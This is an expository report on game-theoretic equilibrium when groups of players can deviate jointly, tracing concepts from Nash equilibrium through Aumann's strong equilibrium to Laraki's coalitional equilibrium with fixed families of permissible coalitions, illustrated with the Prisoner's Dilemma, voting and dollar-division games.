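# Equilibrium when groups can deviate: from Nash equilibrium to strong equilibrium

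## Strategic games, joint deviations and the coalitions allowed to make them

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as their own. Much of it concerns equilibrium, a combination of choices that nobody has reason to change. In Nash equilibrium, the best-known version, no individual has reason to change their choice alone. But firms, voters and governments also act in groups, and two or three of them may all gain by changing their choices together even when none would gain by changing alone. In 1959 the mathematician Robert Aumann proposed a version, now called strong equilibrium, that rules out every such joint change. Later work has added concepts between the two, which differ mainly in which groups may change their choices and how.

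### Games, strategies and coalitions

A strategic game consists of a set N of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff function g_i for each player i, which attaches a number to every combination of strategies. A strategy profile s is one strategy for each player, and g_i(s) is what player i receives when everyone plays according to s. Players want higher numbers. (In games about traffic or shared equipment the numbers are often costs, and then players want lower ones.)

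Players may also randomise. In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, Nash (1950) defined a mixed strategy as a probability distribution over a player's finite list of "pure" strategies. The payoff from a profile of mixed strategies is the expected payoff when each player randomises independently.

A coalition is any non-empty set of players, including a set of one. A game with n players has 2^n − 1 coalitions, so there are three with two players and 1,023 with ten. In a joint deviation from the profile s, the members of a coalition S switch simultaneously to new strategies t_S while everyone outside S keeps their strategies s_-S. The new profile is (t_S, s_-S). The deviation is profitable when every member of S is strictly better off than at s.

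To rule out profitable deviations by a coalition, one has to check mixed strategies as well as pure ones. For a single player, pure strategies are enough, because expected payoff is linear in the player's own probabilities. If a player can gain by switching alone to a mixed strategy, some pure strategy also gives a gain. This is not true for coalitions, as a small game from Aumann (1960), *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information*, shows. Player 1 can end the game at once, which pays 2 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, or let player 2 choose between the payoffs (6, 0) and (0, 6). Suppose player 1 ends the game and player 2 would have chosen (0, 6). Neither gains by changing alone. No joint change to pure strategies helps both, because if player 1 continues, either pure choice by player 2 leaves one of them with 0. But if player 1 continues and player 2 tosses a fair coin, each expects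 3, so both are better off.

### The definition, and its two extremes

What remains is to say which coalitions may deviate. Laraki (2009), in *Coalitional Equilibria of Strategic Games*, makes this an explicit ingredient, a family C of permissible coalitions, on the ground that in voting or market competition some groupings are too unnatural to coordinate. The definition is then:

> A profile s is a coalitional equilibrium for C if there is no coalition S in C with strategies t_S such that g_i(t_S, s_-S) > g_i(s) for every i in S.

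Coalitions must be non-empty because the condition "every member gains" holds trivially for a coalition with no members. If the family of allowed coalitions included the empty one, no game would have an equilibrium.

If C contains only the single-player coalitions, the condition becomes that no player i has a strategy t_i with g_i(t_i, s_-i) > g_i(s). Each player's strategy then earns the most it can against the others' strategies, which is Nash's definition of an equilibrium point. If C contains every coalition, the condition defines what Aumann called a "strong equilibrium point", a profile from which no coalition can raise the payoffs of all its members while the remaining players keep their strategies. Each family between these extremes gives its own concept, and a common choice is to limit coalitions by size. For example, *Strong Nash equilibria and mixed strategies* (Braggion, Gatti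 and colleagues, 2015) studies k-strong equilibria, where only groups of k or fewer players may deviate, on the reasoning that in practice only small groups can form.

Enlarging the family of allowed coalitions can remove equilibria but never add them. Let C be contained in a larger family C′, and let s be a coalitional equilibrium for C′. No coalition in C′ has a profitable joint deviation from s. Every coalition in C is also in C′, so s is an equilibrium for C too.

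It follows that a strong equilibrium is a coalitional equilibrium for every family of coalitions. If a game has no equilibrium for some family, adding coalitions to that family will not produce one. The equilibria for the union of two families are exactly the profiles that are equilibria for each family, which makes the next example quick to solve.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma under three families

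In the Prisoner's Dilemma each of two players either cooperates or defects. The payoffs, player 1's first, are:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let p be the probability that player 1 cooperates and q the probability that player 2 does. Player 1's expected payoff is 3pq + 4(1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q), and the terms in pq cancel to leave

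g_1 = 1 + 3q − p, and likewise g_2 = 1 + 3p − q.

So a player who cooperates for certain, instead of defecting for certain, gives up 1 and hands the other player 3.

*Only single players may deviate.* Player 1 does better with a smaller p whatever q is, and the same holds for player 2 with p and q swapped. The only equilibrium is therefore mutual defection, p = q = 0, where each player gets 1.

*Only the pair may deviate.* Suppose the two players together change p by a and q by b. Player 1 gains 3b − a and player 2 gains 3a − b, so both gain only if b lies above a/3 and below 3a. This is possible only if a is positive, and then b is positive too, so both players must cooperate more than before. If p and q are both below 1, raising each by the same small amount e gives each player a gain of 2e. If either probability is already 1, no profitable deviation exists. The equilibria are thus all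 the profiles in which at least one player cooperates for certain. They include mutual cooperation, but also the profile in which player 1 cooperates and player 2 defects, with payoffs 0 and 4.

*Single players and the pair may deviate.* An equilibrium must now be in both of the previous lists. The first contains only mutual defection, and the second contains only profiles in which at least one player cooperates with probability 1, so no coalitional equilibrium exists. A two-player game has no other coalitions, so this also proves that the Prisoner's Dilemma has no strong equilibrium.

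Letting the players coordinate their randomising does not help. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, prove the same result for correlated strategies, which draw a whole profile from one probability distribution, so the players' choices need not be independent. Their payoffs are different numbers in the same order, so the argument carries over. If the distribution gives any weight to a profile in which someone cooperates, that player gains by defecting. All the weight must therefore fall on mutual defection, which the pair would leave for mutual cooperation. The paper attributes the difficulty to players who belong to several coalitions with incompatible aims. Here each player belongs both to the pair and to a coalition of one.

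The pair-only case also shows why C must contain the single players to guarantee that every coalitional equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. When C contains them, the guarantee follows from the shrinking result above. Without them, the profile where player 1 cooperates and player 2 defects is stable because player 1 may not deviate alone. It is not a Nash equilibrium, since player 1 gets 0 and could get 1 by defecting. Including only some of the single players gives odder results still. If the pair and player 1 may deviate but player 2 may not deviate alone, the only equilibrium is for player 1 to defect and player 2 to cooperate, with payoffs of 4 and 0.

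Laraki's definition does not require C to include single-player coalitions, so a reader has to check whether each concept allows them. This matters when the permissible coalitions are the blocks of a partition, which divide up the players without overlap. *On Existence of Equilibrium Under Social Coalition Structures* (Caskurlu, Ekici and Kizilkaya, 2019) reports an earlier theorem by Anshelevich and colleagues that, in games where agents choose among shared resources, some profile is both a partition equilibrium and a Nash equilibrium. Stating both properties would be redundant if every partition equilibrium were a Nash equilibrium.

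### Strict gains, weak gains and other tests

Laraki and Aumann count a deviation as profitable only if every member strictly gains. Many authors use a looser test, which requires only that no member loses and at least one gains. A profile that is stable against all coalitions under this looser test is a super-strong equilibrium. Because the looser test admits more deviations, every super-strong equilibrium is a strong equilibrium, but not every strong equilibrium is super-strong.

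*Stability Scores* (Feldman, Meir and Tennenholtz, 2011) gives an example in which six agents choose among four identical resources in each of two rounds. An agent's cost in each round is the number of agents on its resource. In any reasonable arrangement, two agents share a resource at a cost of 2 each, and some other resource has a single user. If one of the two moves to that resource, the mover's cost stays at 2 and the partner's falls to 1. The pair therefore has a deviation in the weak sense, since the partner gains and the mover is no worse off. Some arrangements in this game are strong equilibria, but none is super-strong.

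Which test is better depends on whether one thinks an agent would move as a favour to others. Feldman and colleagues regard protection against such favours as a natural requirement. But an agent who gains nothing has no reason of their own to go along, and the strict test leaves more games with an equilibrium. The two tests sometimes give the same equilibria, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma when only the pair is permissible. Readers still need to check which test a paper uses before comparing results, because Caskurlu and colleagues use the weak test, though their definition otherwise matches Laraki's.

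Two further tests make it even easier for a coalition to deviate. Liu and colleagues let a coalition deviate if its total payoff rises (or its average, which is equivalent), assuming that members can share the proceeds afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the two payoffs add up to 2 + 2p + 2q, so when only the pair may deviate, mutual cooperation is the only stable profile. The loosest test, which the French mathematician Claude Berge applied to coalitions of all players but one, lets a coalition deviate if any member gains, even at the others' expense. In a later paper, *Coalitional Nash Equilibria* (2014), Laraki calls the resulting stability condition too demanding. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, no profile is stable in Berge's sense when the pair may deviate, because at least one player always gets less than the top payoff of 4, and the pair can move to a profile that gives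 that player 4.

All four tests are equivalent for a coalition of one, so the choice between them matters only for equilibrium concepts that, unlike Nash equilibrium, allow larger coalitions to deviate.

### What the definition takes for granted

The definition assumes that outsiders keep their actions fixed while the coalition deviates, and that members carry out whatever they have agreed. Ali and Liu (2019), in *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, draw attention to both assumptions. They describe a coalition's power by the outcomes it can reach from a given starting point, and observe that holding outsiders' actions fixed is one way to determine those outcomes, while other assumptions about outsiders give different ones. They also note that they do not require each member's new action to be an individual best response.

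In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is not stable against a joint deviation because the two players could agree to cooperate. Once they have agreed, though, each can raise their own payoff from 3 to 4 by breaking the agreement if the other keeps it. It is therefore reasonable to doubt that the agreement undermines mutual defection, which is stable again if such agreements are disregarded. There is no reason to disregard them if the players can bind themselves.

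The rival concepts therefore differ in which coalitions they allow, what a coalition may do (including whether its members must want to keep to their agreement), and how everyone else responds.

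## The two extremes: only single players may deviate, or every coalition may

### Nash's case: players who act alone

The argument for letting only single players deviate is that players may be unable to coordinate. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, assumed that each player acts independently, "without collaboration or communication with any of the others". Players then cannot agree on a joint deviation, so each can change only their own strategy. Nash contrasted this with cooperative games, in which players form coalitions and an umpire enforces their agreements. He considered poker the most obvious application of his theory, because fair play there forbids teaming up.

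The restriction also makes a general existence theorem possible. In 1950 Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has an equilibrium once players may use mixed strategies, and the 1951 paper gives an improved proof. Take any profile s. For each player i and pure strategy a, let φ_ia be the amount i would gain by switching to a while the others keep to s, or zero if i would not gain. Then shift every player towards the strategies that offer gains, by changing the probability of a from s_ia to

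(s_ia + φ_ia) / (1 + the sum of φ_ib over all of i's pure strategies b).

This rule is a continuous map from the set of mixed profiles to itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one profile unchanged.

Suppose the map leaves s unchanged. Player i's payoff is an average over the pure strategies i uses, so at least one of them, say a, gives i no more than that average, and φ_ia is zero. The probability of a then stays the same only if the denominator is 1, which requires every φ_ib to be zero. So no player can gain by switching to a pure strategy or, by linearity, to a mixed one, and s is a Nash equilibrium.

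The last step fails for larger coalitions, as in Aumann's coin-toss game. No repair can make the proof cover every coalition, because the Prisoner's Dilemma has no strong equilibrium.

### Aumann's case: players who can coordinate

Hart and Neyman (1995), in *Game and Economic Theory*, place strong equilibrium within Aumann's work on repeated games, in which the same players meet again and again. Aumann argued in 1960 that a "steady state" in a long sequence of plays must be an "acceptable point", where the players outside any coalition can prevent its members from all getting more. If a point is not acceptable, some coalition can improve on it whatever the others do, so its members would tend to move away. He formalized the steady state as a strong equilibrium of the whole sequence of plays.

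This reasoning requires players to coordinate, which the rules of a non-cooperative game seem to forbid. Aumann replied that concerted action would probably arise anyway, through a "silent gentlemen's agreement" that nobody can prevent. The rules can stop players only from correlating their mixed strategies, for example by basing their choices on a shared coin toss. He was writing about the outsiders who hold a deviating coalition in check, but the point applies equally to the coalition itself. If he was right, Nash's assumption that players do not collaborate seldom holds, and anyone who predicts that a group will pass up a joint gain needs to explain why.

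Repetition matters to Aumann's argument because it lets players discover joint gains and learn whether their partners keep their word. The argument therefore gives weaker support to strong equilibrium in a game played only once.

### Efficiency, weak and strict

A profile is weakly Pareto efficient if no other available profile makes everyone strictly better off. Braggion and colleagues point out that, by definition, a strong equilibrium is weakly Pareto efficient for each coalition. If the strategies of the players outside a coalition S are held fixed, the members of S cannot reach a profile that makes all of them strictly better off. When S contains all the players, this means that no profile in the whole game is strictly better for everyone. A Nash equilibrium guarantees weak Pareto efficiency only for single-player coalitions.

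A weakly efficient outcome can still leave room to make one player better off without hurting anyone else. Suppose player 1 has no choice to make and player 2 chooses between two strategies. Player 2 receives 0 from either, while player 1 receives 0 from one and 1 from the other. The strategy that gives player 1 nothing is a strong equilibrium, because player 2 gains nothing by switching. It is not super-strong, because the pair can make player 1 better off without making player 2 worse off. A super-strong equilibrium is strictly Pareto efficient for each coalition, meaning that no profile that the coalition can reach is better for one member and worse for none.

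In the one-round resource games of Feldman and colleagues, every Nash equilibrium is strong, but many of these games have no super-strong equilibrium, which is a stricter standard, even when only pairs may deviate.

The two concepts differ largely because of ties. If no player has the same payoff at two different pure profiles, a joint switch between pure profiles changes every coalition member's payoff, so a member who does not lose must gain. The two tests then agree on all such switches. Ties are common in votes, where many combinations of ballots give the same result, and in games about shared resources, where an agent's cost may depend only on how many agents use a resource.

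### A vote with three possible results

Ambrus (2006), in *Coalitional Rationalizability*, describes a vote in which Nash equilibrium excludes no result at all. Three voters can keep the status quo S or replace it with A or B. A new alternative wins only if at least two voters turn up and vote for it. The voters value the results as follows, and anyone who votes also pays a cost c between 0 and 1:

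| | A wins | B wins | S stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Voter 1** | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Voter 2** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Voter 3** | 0 | 2 | 1 |

There is a Nash equilibrium for each result:

- All three stay at home and S remains. A single vote would change nothing and cost c.
- Voters 1 and 3 vote for B, and voter 2 stays at home. If voter 1 or voter 3 dropped out, S would return and leave that voter worse off, while voter 2 cannot stop B alone.
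- Voters 1 and 2 vote for A, and voter 3 stays at home, for similar reasons.

None of these equilibria is better for all three voters than another, because each voter has a different least favourite result. Allowing all three to deviate together therefore doesn't help us choose among the equilibria, but allowing voters 1 and 2 to deviate as a pair does. If they both vote for A, each gets 2 − c, which is more than 1. They get 0 and 1 in the first equilibrium, and 1 − c and 0 in the second, so they would leave either one.

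The equilibrium in which A wins is safe against joint deviations in pure strategies. Voter 1 or voter 2 can do better than 2 − c only if A wins without their vote, which requires voter 3 to give up c to bring about their own worst result. So if voters cannot randomise, only this third equilibrium survives.

But none of the three equilibria is strong once voters may use mixed strategies. Let c be 0.5, and suppose that voter 1 still votes for A, voter 2 stays at home, and voter 3 votes for A with probability 0.6 and otherwise stays at home. Voter 2 now expects 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, up from 1.5, and voter 3 expects 0.6 × (−0.5) + 0.4 × 1 = 0.1, up from 0. Voter 2 saves the cost of voting and voter 3 gains a chance of keeping the status quo, both at voter 1's expense. The same kind of bargain exists for every c between 0 and 1, if voter 3 votes for A with a probability between 1 − c and 1/(1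 + c).

With free voting (c = 0), all three profiles are still Nash equilibria, and the third is strong in the full sense. Voters 1 and 2 already have their top payoff of 2, so no coalition containing either can gain, and voter 3 cannot change the result alone. Every other strong equilibrium must also produce A with certainty, because otherwise voters 1 and 2 would both expect less than 2 and could both get 2 by voting for A. Strong equilibrium therefore narrows three possible results to one when voting is free, but not when voting has even a small cost.

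### Why strong equilibria are usually in pure strategies

Allowing mixed strategies guarantees that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, but it does little to help strong equilibria exist. Dubey (1983), in *Inefficiency of Nash Equilibria*, proved that in generic finite games every player uses a pure strategy at a strong equilibrium. "Generic" means that the result holds for a set of games that is open (small enough changes in payoffs keep a game in the set) and dense (any game outside the set has games in the set arbitrarily close to it). Dubey counted a deviation as profitable if it helped some members of the coalition and hurt none, so his strong equilibria are what this report calls super-strong.

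The reason is easiest to see when two players both randomise at a Nash equilibrium. Each must be indifferent among the pure strategies they use, since otherwise they would drop the worse ones. A small shift in player 1's probabilities among those strategies therefore leaves player 1's payoff unchanged. It usually changes player 2's payoff, and player 1 can choose a direction that raises it. Player 2 can do the same for player 1. If the shifts are small enough, both players gain from deviating together, because the interaction between the shifts is too small to cancel the gains. If only one player randomises, two of that player's pure strategies must tie exactly against opponents who play pure strategies, and almost any change in the game's payoffs breaks the tie.

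Games of pure conflict are exceptions. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. In the only Nash equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability 1/2. This is also a strong equilibrium, because whatever one player gains the other loses.

Braggion and colleagues extend Dubey's result in several ways, including an exact description of the exceptions for two players. If we plot each outcome that can occur at a mixed strong equilibrium as a point whose coordinates are the two payoffs, the points must all lie on one straight line. The line slopes downwards, as in matching pennies, or is horizontal or vertical, so one player gets the same payoff at all these outcomes. For a super-strong equilibrium, only the downward slope is possible. Payoffs drawn at random almost never line up in this way.

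They show that in almost every game, with any number of players, every equilibrium that is stable against deviations by single players and pairs is in pure strategies. The result therefore also covers k-strong equilibria for every k from 2 upwards.

They also show that with three players the exceptions can look quite different. In their example each player has two strategies, and in six of the eight pure profiles one player gets 2 and the others get nothing. In the other two profiles nobody gets anything. When all three randomise equally, each expects 0.5, and the profile is a super-strong equilibrium. Yet a quarter of the time all three get nothing, which is worse for each of them than the expected payoff. With two players, no outcome of a mixed strong equilibrium can be strictly worse for both than another of its outcomes. The three-player equilibrium depends on the players randomising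 independently. If they could use a common random device to pick one of the six rewarding profiles with equal probability, each would expect two thirds.

Purity makes strong equilibria easier to look for. In a two-player game one can test each pure profile for stability, and Braggion and colleagues show that this takes little time on average once small random changes are made to the payoffs. In the worst case, deciding whether a strong equilibrium exists is NP-complete, so no known fast method always works. Purity also makes strong equilibria rarer. Many games, including matching pennies, have a Nash equilibrium only in mixed strategies, and almost all such games have no strong equilibrium.

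### Outcomes that everyone would abandon

The usual objection to Nash equilibrium is that it allows profiles that all the players would leave if they could move together. Two of Nash's 1951 examples have this problem. In one, each player gets 1 if both choose their first strategies and 0 otherwise. It is an equilibrium for both to choose their second strategies, because neither can get more than 0 by moving alone. In the other, which has the structure of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets −1 at the only equilibrium, although another profile would give both players 1.

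The equilibrium in the second example is easier to defend, because either player would gain by breaking an unenforced agreement on the better profile. In the first example, the agreement would hold without enforcement, since a player who expects the other to keep it does best to keep it too. The bad equilibrium there, which Nash labelled "an example of instability", can be defended only by assuming that the players cannot communicate.

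Nash proposed treating communication between players as part of the game. Each step of the negotiation becomes a move in a larger game, and one looks for that game's ordinary equilibria. On this view, no separate concept for coalitions is necessary. Nash reported that he had used the method to obtain values for all finite two-person cooperative games and some with more players. He added that the difficulty was now to find a convincing model of the negotiation.

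However, a larger game does not by itself remove the bad equilibrium. If each player ignores the other's messages, the messages have no effect, and ignoring them remains optimal. *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* (Heller and Kuzmics, 2020) finds a large and varied set of equilibria in coordination games where players talk before they act. It then keeps only the equilibria that would survive new chances to talk and renegotiate. In these, the players choose their jointly preferred outcome whenever there is one. The added condition concerns what the players could do together, so a test on single players was not enough in this case.

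### Missing equilibria and private talk

Braggion and colleagues report two common criticisms of strong equilibrium: many games have none, and it assumes unlimited private communication. One game with no strong equilibrium is voting on the division of a dollar, a classic game that Ambrus adapts. Three players vote secretly for a division, and any division with at least two votes takes effect. If no division gets two votes, the dollar is lost. Every division is the result of some Nash equilibrium, since if all three players vote for it, no single change of vote matters. But two players can always gain by changing their votes together. If some player expects a positive amount, the other two together expect less than the full dollar, so they can vote for a division that gives them the whole dollar and leaves both better off. If nobody expects anything, any two players can vote to split the dollar.

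Aumann's idea of a steady state suggests a reply. If some coalition can always do better, the players will keep changing their strategies, and a theory that predicted a resting point would be wrong. Aumann noted that some games with three or more players have no acceptable point. Ambrus concludes instead that a concept that gives no answer in a natural class of games is doubtful even where it does give one. The dollar game partly supports Ambrus, because three people who vote once will produce some result, and strong equilibrium doesn't help predict it. But Aumann's reply is stronger when the vote is repeated, because each losing player can then tempt one of the winners with a better offer.

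*On Perfectly Coalition-proof Nash Equilibria* argues that people in real life almost always have some direct or indirect way to communicate, and that nothing can stop coalitions from coordinating. This shows that some players will talk, but not that every coalition can do so without outsiders noticing, and outsiders who notice may change their own strategies.

A strong equilibrium is stable whichever coalitions are able to talk, because ruling out some coalitions never removes an equilibrium. The assumption of unlimited talk is needed only to reject a profile. To reject a Nash equilibrium that is not strong, one must believe that a particular coalition can meet and that its members will do what they agreed. Moreno and Wooders (1996) call strong equilibrium too strong on the second ground, since it counts deviations that some of the coalition's own members would go on to break. Coalition-proof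 equilibrium is meant to correct this fault. A profile that is not a Nash equilibrium fails whether or not anyone can talk, as long as each player is free to act alone. Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, accordingly treat Nash's condition as necessary but not sufficient for an agreement that players will keep.

The two extremes therefore give different answers only for profiles that are Nash equilibria but not strong equilibria, and whether these survive depends on which players can coordinate. In the vote with free voting, the status quo falls if voters 1 and 2 can coordinate, and also if voters 1 and 3 can, since they would both prefer B. It stands if only voters 2 and 3 can, because their payoffs always add up to 2, so one can gain only if the other loses. The equilibrium in which B wins falls only if voters 1 and 2 can coordinate.

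## A fixed list of permissible coalitions: Laraki's coalitional equilibrium

If the stability of a profile depends on which players can coordinate, an analyst can specify those groups before looking for equilibria. Laraki built coalitional equilibrium on this idea in two working papers, from 2009 and 2014. In the later paper, Laraki describes the family C of permissible coalitions as "exogenously given", so the theory does not explain why some coalitions are permissible and others are not.

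### Which coalitions Laraki would leave out

Laraki leaves some coalitions out because they "are not natural", so nobody can expect them to coordinate. The examples are the extreme left and the extreme right in a vote, western and eastern countries in the Council of Europe, and firms from different areas in a market.

Leaving a coalition out of C changes the equilibria only if its members could sometimes gain by deviating together. An exclusion that has an effect therefore assumes that they would fail to act on a shared interest. An extreme-left and an extreme-right party may both want a centrist government to fall and still refuse to plan it together, perhaps because their supporters would resent the deal. The list of permissible coalitions can reflect that resentment more easily than payoffs can, because payoffs depend on what the players do and not on whether they arranged it beforehand.

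Laraki singles out one kind of family as particularly interesting, in which the players are divided into non-overlapping blocks P_1, …, P_K and C contains every non-empty subset of each block. Players can try to coordinate only within their own block, because members of different blocks cannot talk to each other. They cannot commit to never deviating, so smaller groups within a block must also be permissible. With ten players in two blocks of five, 62 of the 1,023 possible coalitions are permissible. The equilibria are Nash equilibria if each player forms a separate block, and Aumann's strong equilibria if one block contains everybody.

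### The division game

Much depends on the list of permissible coalitions in the vote on dividing a dollar, where a division takes effect only if at least two of the three players propose it. Let single players always be permissible, and let x_1, x_2 and x_3 be the players' shares.

*Only single players.* These are the Nash equilibria, and any division can result from one if all three players propose it.

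*Single players and {1, 2}.* Player 3 gets nothing at any equilibrium. If player 3 got a positive share x_3, players 1 and 2 could both propose a division that gives player 3 nothing and adds x_3/2 to each of their own shares, and this proposal would win. If no division has two proposals, players 1 and 2 can gain by splitting the dollar. Every division that gives player 3 nothing is stable if all three propose it, because players 1 and 2 already hold the whole dollar and one can gain only if the other loses. This includes the division that gives player 1 everything.

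*Single players, {1, 2} and {2, 3}.* Player 3 gets nothing by the earlier argument about {1, 2}, and player 1 gets nothing by the same argument about {2, 3}, so player 2 gets the whole dollar. It is an equilibrium for all three to propose this, because both pairs include player 2, who cannot gain.

*Single players and all three pairs.* No equilibrium exists, because some pair can gain whatever the shares are.

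These results still hold when players may randomise, because expected shares never add up to more than 1 and the deviations above use pure strategies. Adding the coalition of all three players rules out only profiles that waste some of the dollar, since the players cannot all gain if they already share all of it.

When both {1, 2} and {2, 3} are permissible, player 2 has something close to a veto, because once all three players propose the same division, no permissible coalition can change the result without player 2. Ali and Liu describe the same outcome in negotiations where some players have an actual veto. Those players get the entire surplus in the core, the set of outcomes that no group can improve on for its members.

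Overlapping coalitions like these two pairs are common outside game theory. *Weak Coalitional Equilibrium* (Gavan, 2022) gives the example of free trade agreements. Russia and Vietnam have one, as do Vietnam and Sudan, but Russia and Sudan do not. Gavan finds an equilibrium for such families by letting the shared member choose everyone's strategies to maximize its own payoff. No coalition that includes this member can then make all its members better off. In the division game, player 2 would choose all three proposals and take the dollar, which is the equilibrium found above. The method requires the shared member to belong to every coalition in the overlapping group, so it does not cover player 1 or player 3 deviating alone. These deviations do not break the equilibrium in the division game, because one changed proposal cannot overturn a unanimous vote.

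When coalitions overlap, Laraki's definition allows a shared member to break one agreement to make another, so player 2 may break an agreement with player 1 to deal with player 3. Gavan points out that this gives the most stringent test, since a shared member who had to honour every agreement would have fewer deviations available. Player 2's power in the division game comes from this freedom to play the other two against each other.

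### Families with a particular shape

Other researchers have proposed families of a definite shape. Caskurlu and colleagues trace the limits on coalitions to difficulties of coordination, lack of private communication, and institutions such as alliances. The main shapes are:

| Family | Permissible coalitions | Reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Size cap | All coalitions of at most t players | Large groups find it hard to act together |
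| Partition | Blocks, with every player in exactly one | Players coordinate only within their own group |
| Laminar | Any two coalitions either share no member or one contains the other | Hierarchies, such as departments within the faculties of a university |
| Contiguous | Unbroken stretches of players placed on a line | Neighbours on a street, people in a queue, parties on a left–right scale |
| Centralized | A member and everyone within some distance of that member, with players placed on a plane | Wireless range, or a leader who accepts only people with similar views |
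| Cliques | Groups in a social network whose members all have links to each other | Strangers cannot agree on a joint move |

Capping the size of deviating coalitions gives k-strong equilibrium, which *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* (2024) calls t-strong. The cap depends only on how many players are in a coalition, not on who they are, so it cannot express the idea that some pairs are more likely to cooperate than others. In the division game, every division is an equilibrium with a cap of one and there is no equilibrium with a cap of two, so no cap makes only some divisions equilibria.

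One remedy is to require a minimum gain as well. Liu and colleagues describe a version by Rahn and Schäfer in which a coalition of at most k players deviates only if doing so multiplies every member's payoff by at least α. With k = 2 and α slightly above 1.5, the division game has equilibria again, and all of them give the players nearly equal shares. At equal shares, each pair holds two thirds of the dollar, so it can multiply both members' payoffs by at most 1.5. At any other division, some pair holds less than two thirds and can multiply both payoffs by more than 1.5.

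Caskurlu and colleagues use "partition" more narrowly than Laraki does in his preferred family, because they permit only whole blocks to deviate. If all three players in the division game form one block, any division of the whole dollar is stable under their definition, since the block as a whole cannot improve on it. Under Laraki's, the same block makes every pair permissible, and no equilibrium exists. Permitting only whole blocks suits groups that can hold their members to a common decision, while Laraki's version suits groups that can only talk.

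The hierarchical and spatial shapes give sharper answers. Suppose players 1 and 2 form a department, player 3 works alone, and the three together form a faculty. This family is laminar, and player 3 gets nothing. Now place the players on a line in the order 1, 2, 3 and permit every unbroken stretch. Players 1 and 3 cannot deviate as a pair, so player 2, in the middle, gets the whole dollar. If the line is political, this is an extreme form of the centre's advantage, and it depends entirely on the assumption that the two ends never make a deal without the middle.

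### Cliques that spare their neighbours

*Considerate Equilibrium* (Hoefer, Penn and colleagues, 2010) combines the clique family with a limit on harm. A clique may deviate only if at least one member gains and nobody in the clique or linked to one of its members ends up worse off. A considerate equilibrium is a profile from which no clique can deviate in this way. The idea is that people care about those they are close to, or at least avoid hurting them.

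Partition equilibrium is the special case of considerate equilibrium in which the network consists of separate cliques. If some members of a block change their strategies without hurting the rest, the move also counts as a deviation by the whole block in which the others keep their strategies. This reasoning fails for Laraki's blocks, where a few members may gain at the expense of the others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, mutual cooperation is a considerate equilibrium if the two players are linked, because defecting would hurt a neighbour. If the two form one of Laraki's blocks, no equilibrium exists.

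Adding coalitions to a fixed list can only remove equilibria, but with consideration, adding a link can create them. Suppose only players 1 and 2 in the division game have a link. They may take player 3's share, so player 3 gets nothing. Now add a link between players 2 and 3. The pair {2, 3} becomes a clique, but player 3 is now a neighbour of player 2, so players 1 and 2 may no longer take from player 3. Players 2 and 3 may not take from player 1 either, because player 1 is also a neighbour of player 2. Every division is therefore stable if all three players propose it. A new link creates a possible coalition and also a person whom others must not harm, and in this game the second effect is stronger.

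### How the shapes nest

Caskurlu and colleagues prove that every partition is laminar, every laminar family is contiguous, and every contiguous family is centralized. A partition is laminar because its blocks never overlap. For a laminar family, one can arrange the players in a line that keeps each coalition's members next to each other. The coalition of all players fits any line, so one can set it aside, put the members of a largest remaining coalition first and everyone else after them, and then order each part by the same rule. Every other coalition lies entirely within one part, because two coalitions in a laminar family overlap only if one contains the other.

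The line case becomes a case of the plane with circles if the gap after each player is longer than the longest permissible coalition ending with that player. A circle centred on a coalition's last member can then reach back exactly to its first member without reaching the next player.

None of these steps works in reverse. The family {1, 2}, {2, 3} is contiguous but not laminar, because the pairs overlap and neither contains the other. Four players at the corners of a square give a family that is centralized but not contiguous. A circle centered on each player, with radius equal to the side of the square, contains every player except the one at the opposite corner. The family therefore contains all four groups of three, and no ordering of the players on a line makes each group an unbroken stretch.

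The theorem shows that the kinds of families nest, but their equilibria need not. In the division game, player 2 gets nothing in equilibrium under the laminar family consisting of the single players and {1, 3}, but gets everything under the contiguous family with {1, 2} and {2, 3}, so the two families have no equilibrium in common. Because the kinds nest, a guarantee of existence for every contiguous family also covers every laminar family and every partition. Similarly, a laminar family without an equilibrium in some game is also a counterexample for the contiguous and centralized kinds. With size caps, the equilibria do nest. Raising the cap only adds coalitions, so any equilibrium under the higher cap is also an equilibrium under the lower one.

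A size cap of two or more, with at least three players, falls outside this chain, and so do Laraki's blocks if any block has three or more members. Both permit all three pairs from some group of three players, which no centralized family can do. Each pair's circle would have to be centred on one of its members. If one player were the centre for two pairs, the larger circle would contain all three players. So each player would have to be the centre for exactly one pair, for instance player 1 for {1, 2}, player 2 for {2, 3} and player 3 for {1, 3}. Player 1 would then be closer to 2 than to 3, player 2 closer to 3 than to 1, and player 3 closer to 1 than to 2, which is impossible. The three-player division game therefore has an equilibrium for every partition, laminar, contiguous or centralized family.

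The shapes also differ in how many coalitions they allow. With ten players, a partition has at most 10 coalitions, a laminar family at most 19, a contiguous family at most 55 and a centralized family fewer than 100. A cap of two players per coalition also allows 55. But the number of coalitions does not determine whether an equilibrium exists. With three players, a cap of two and a full contiguous family each allow six coalitions, but the division game has an equilibrium only under the contiguous family.

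### Does the list decide the answer?

One objection to a fixed list is that the analyst can get almost any result by choosing which coalitions are on it. In the division game, the analyst can give the dollar to any player by listing the two pairs that include that player, and equal shares are stable only if no pair is listed. An analyst who picks the list after seeing the outcome can therefore explain almost any outcome.

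Nash and Aumann also use lists, but that only partly justifies Laraki's. Nash assumes that no two players ever coordinate, and Aumann assumes that any group might. Both assumptions are often false. Laraki's list, unlike theirs, can be adjusted to fit a particular case, so it needs support from evidence other than the outcome it is meant to explain.

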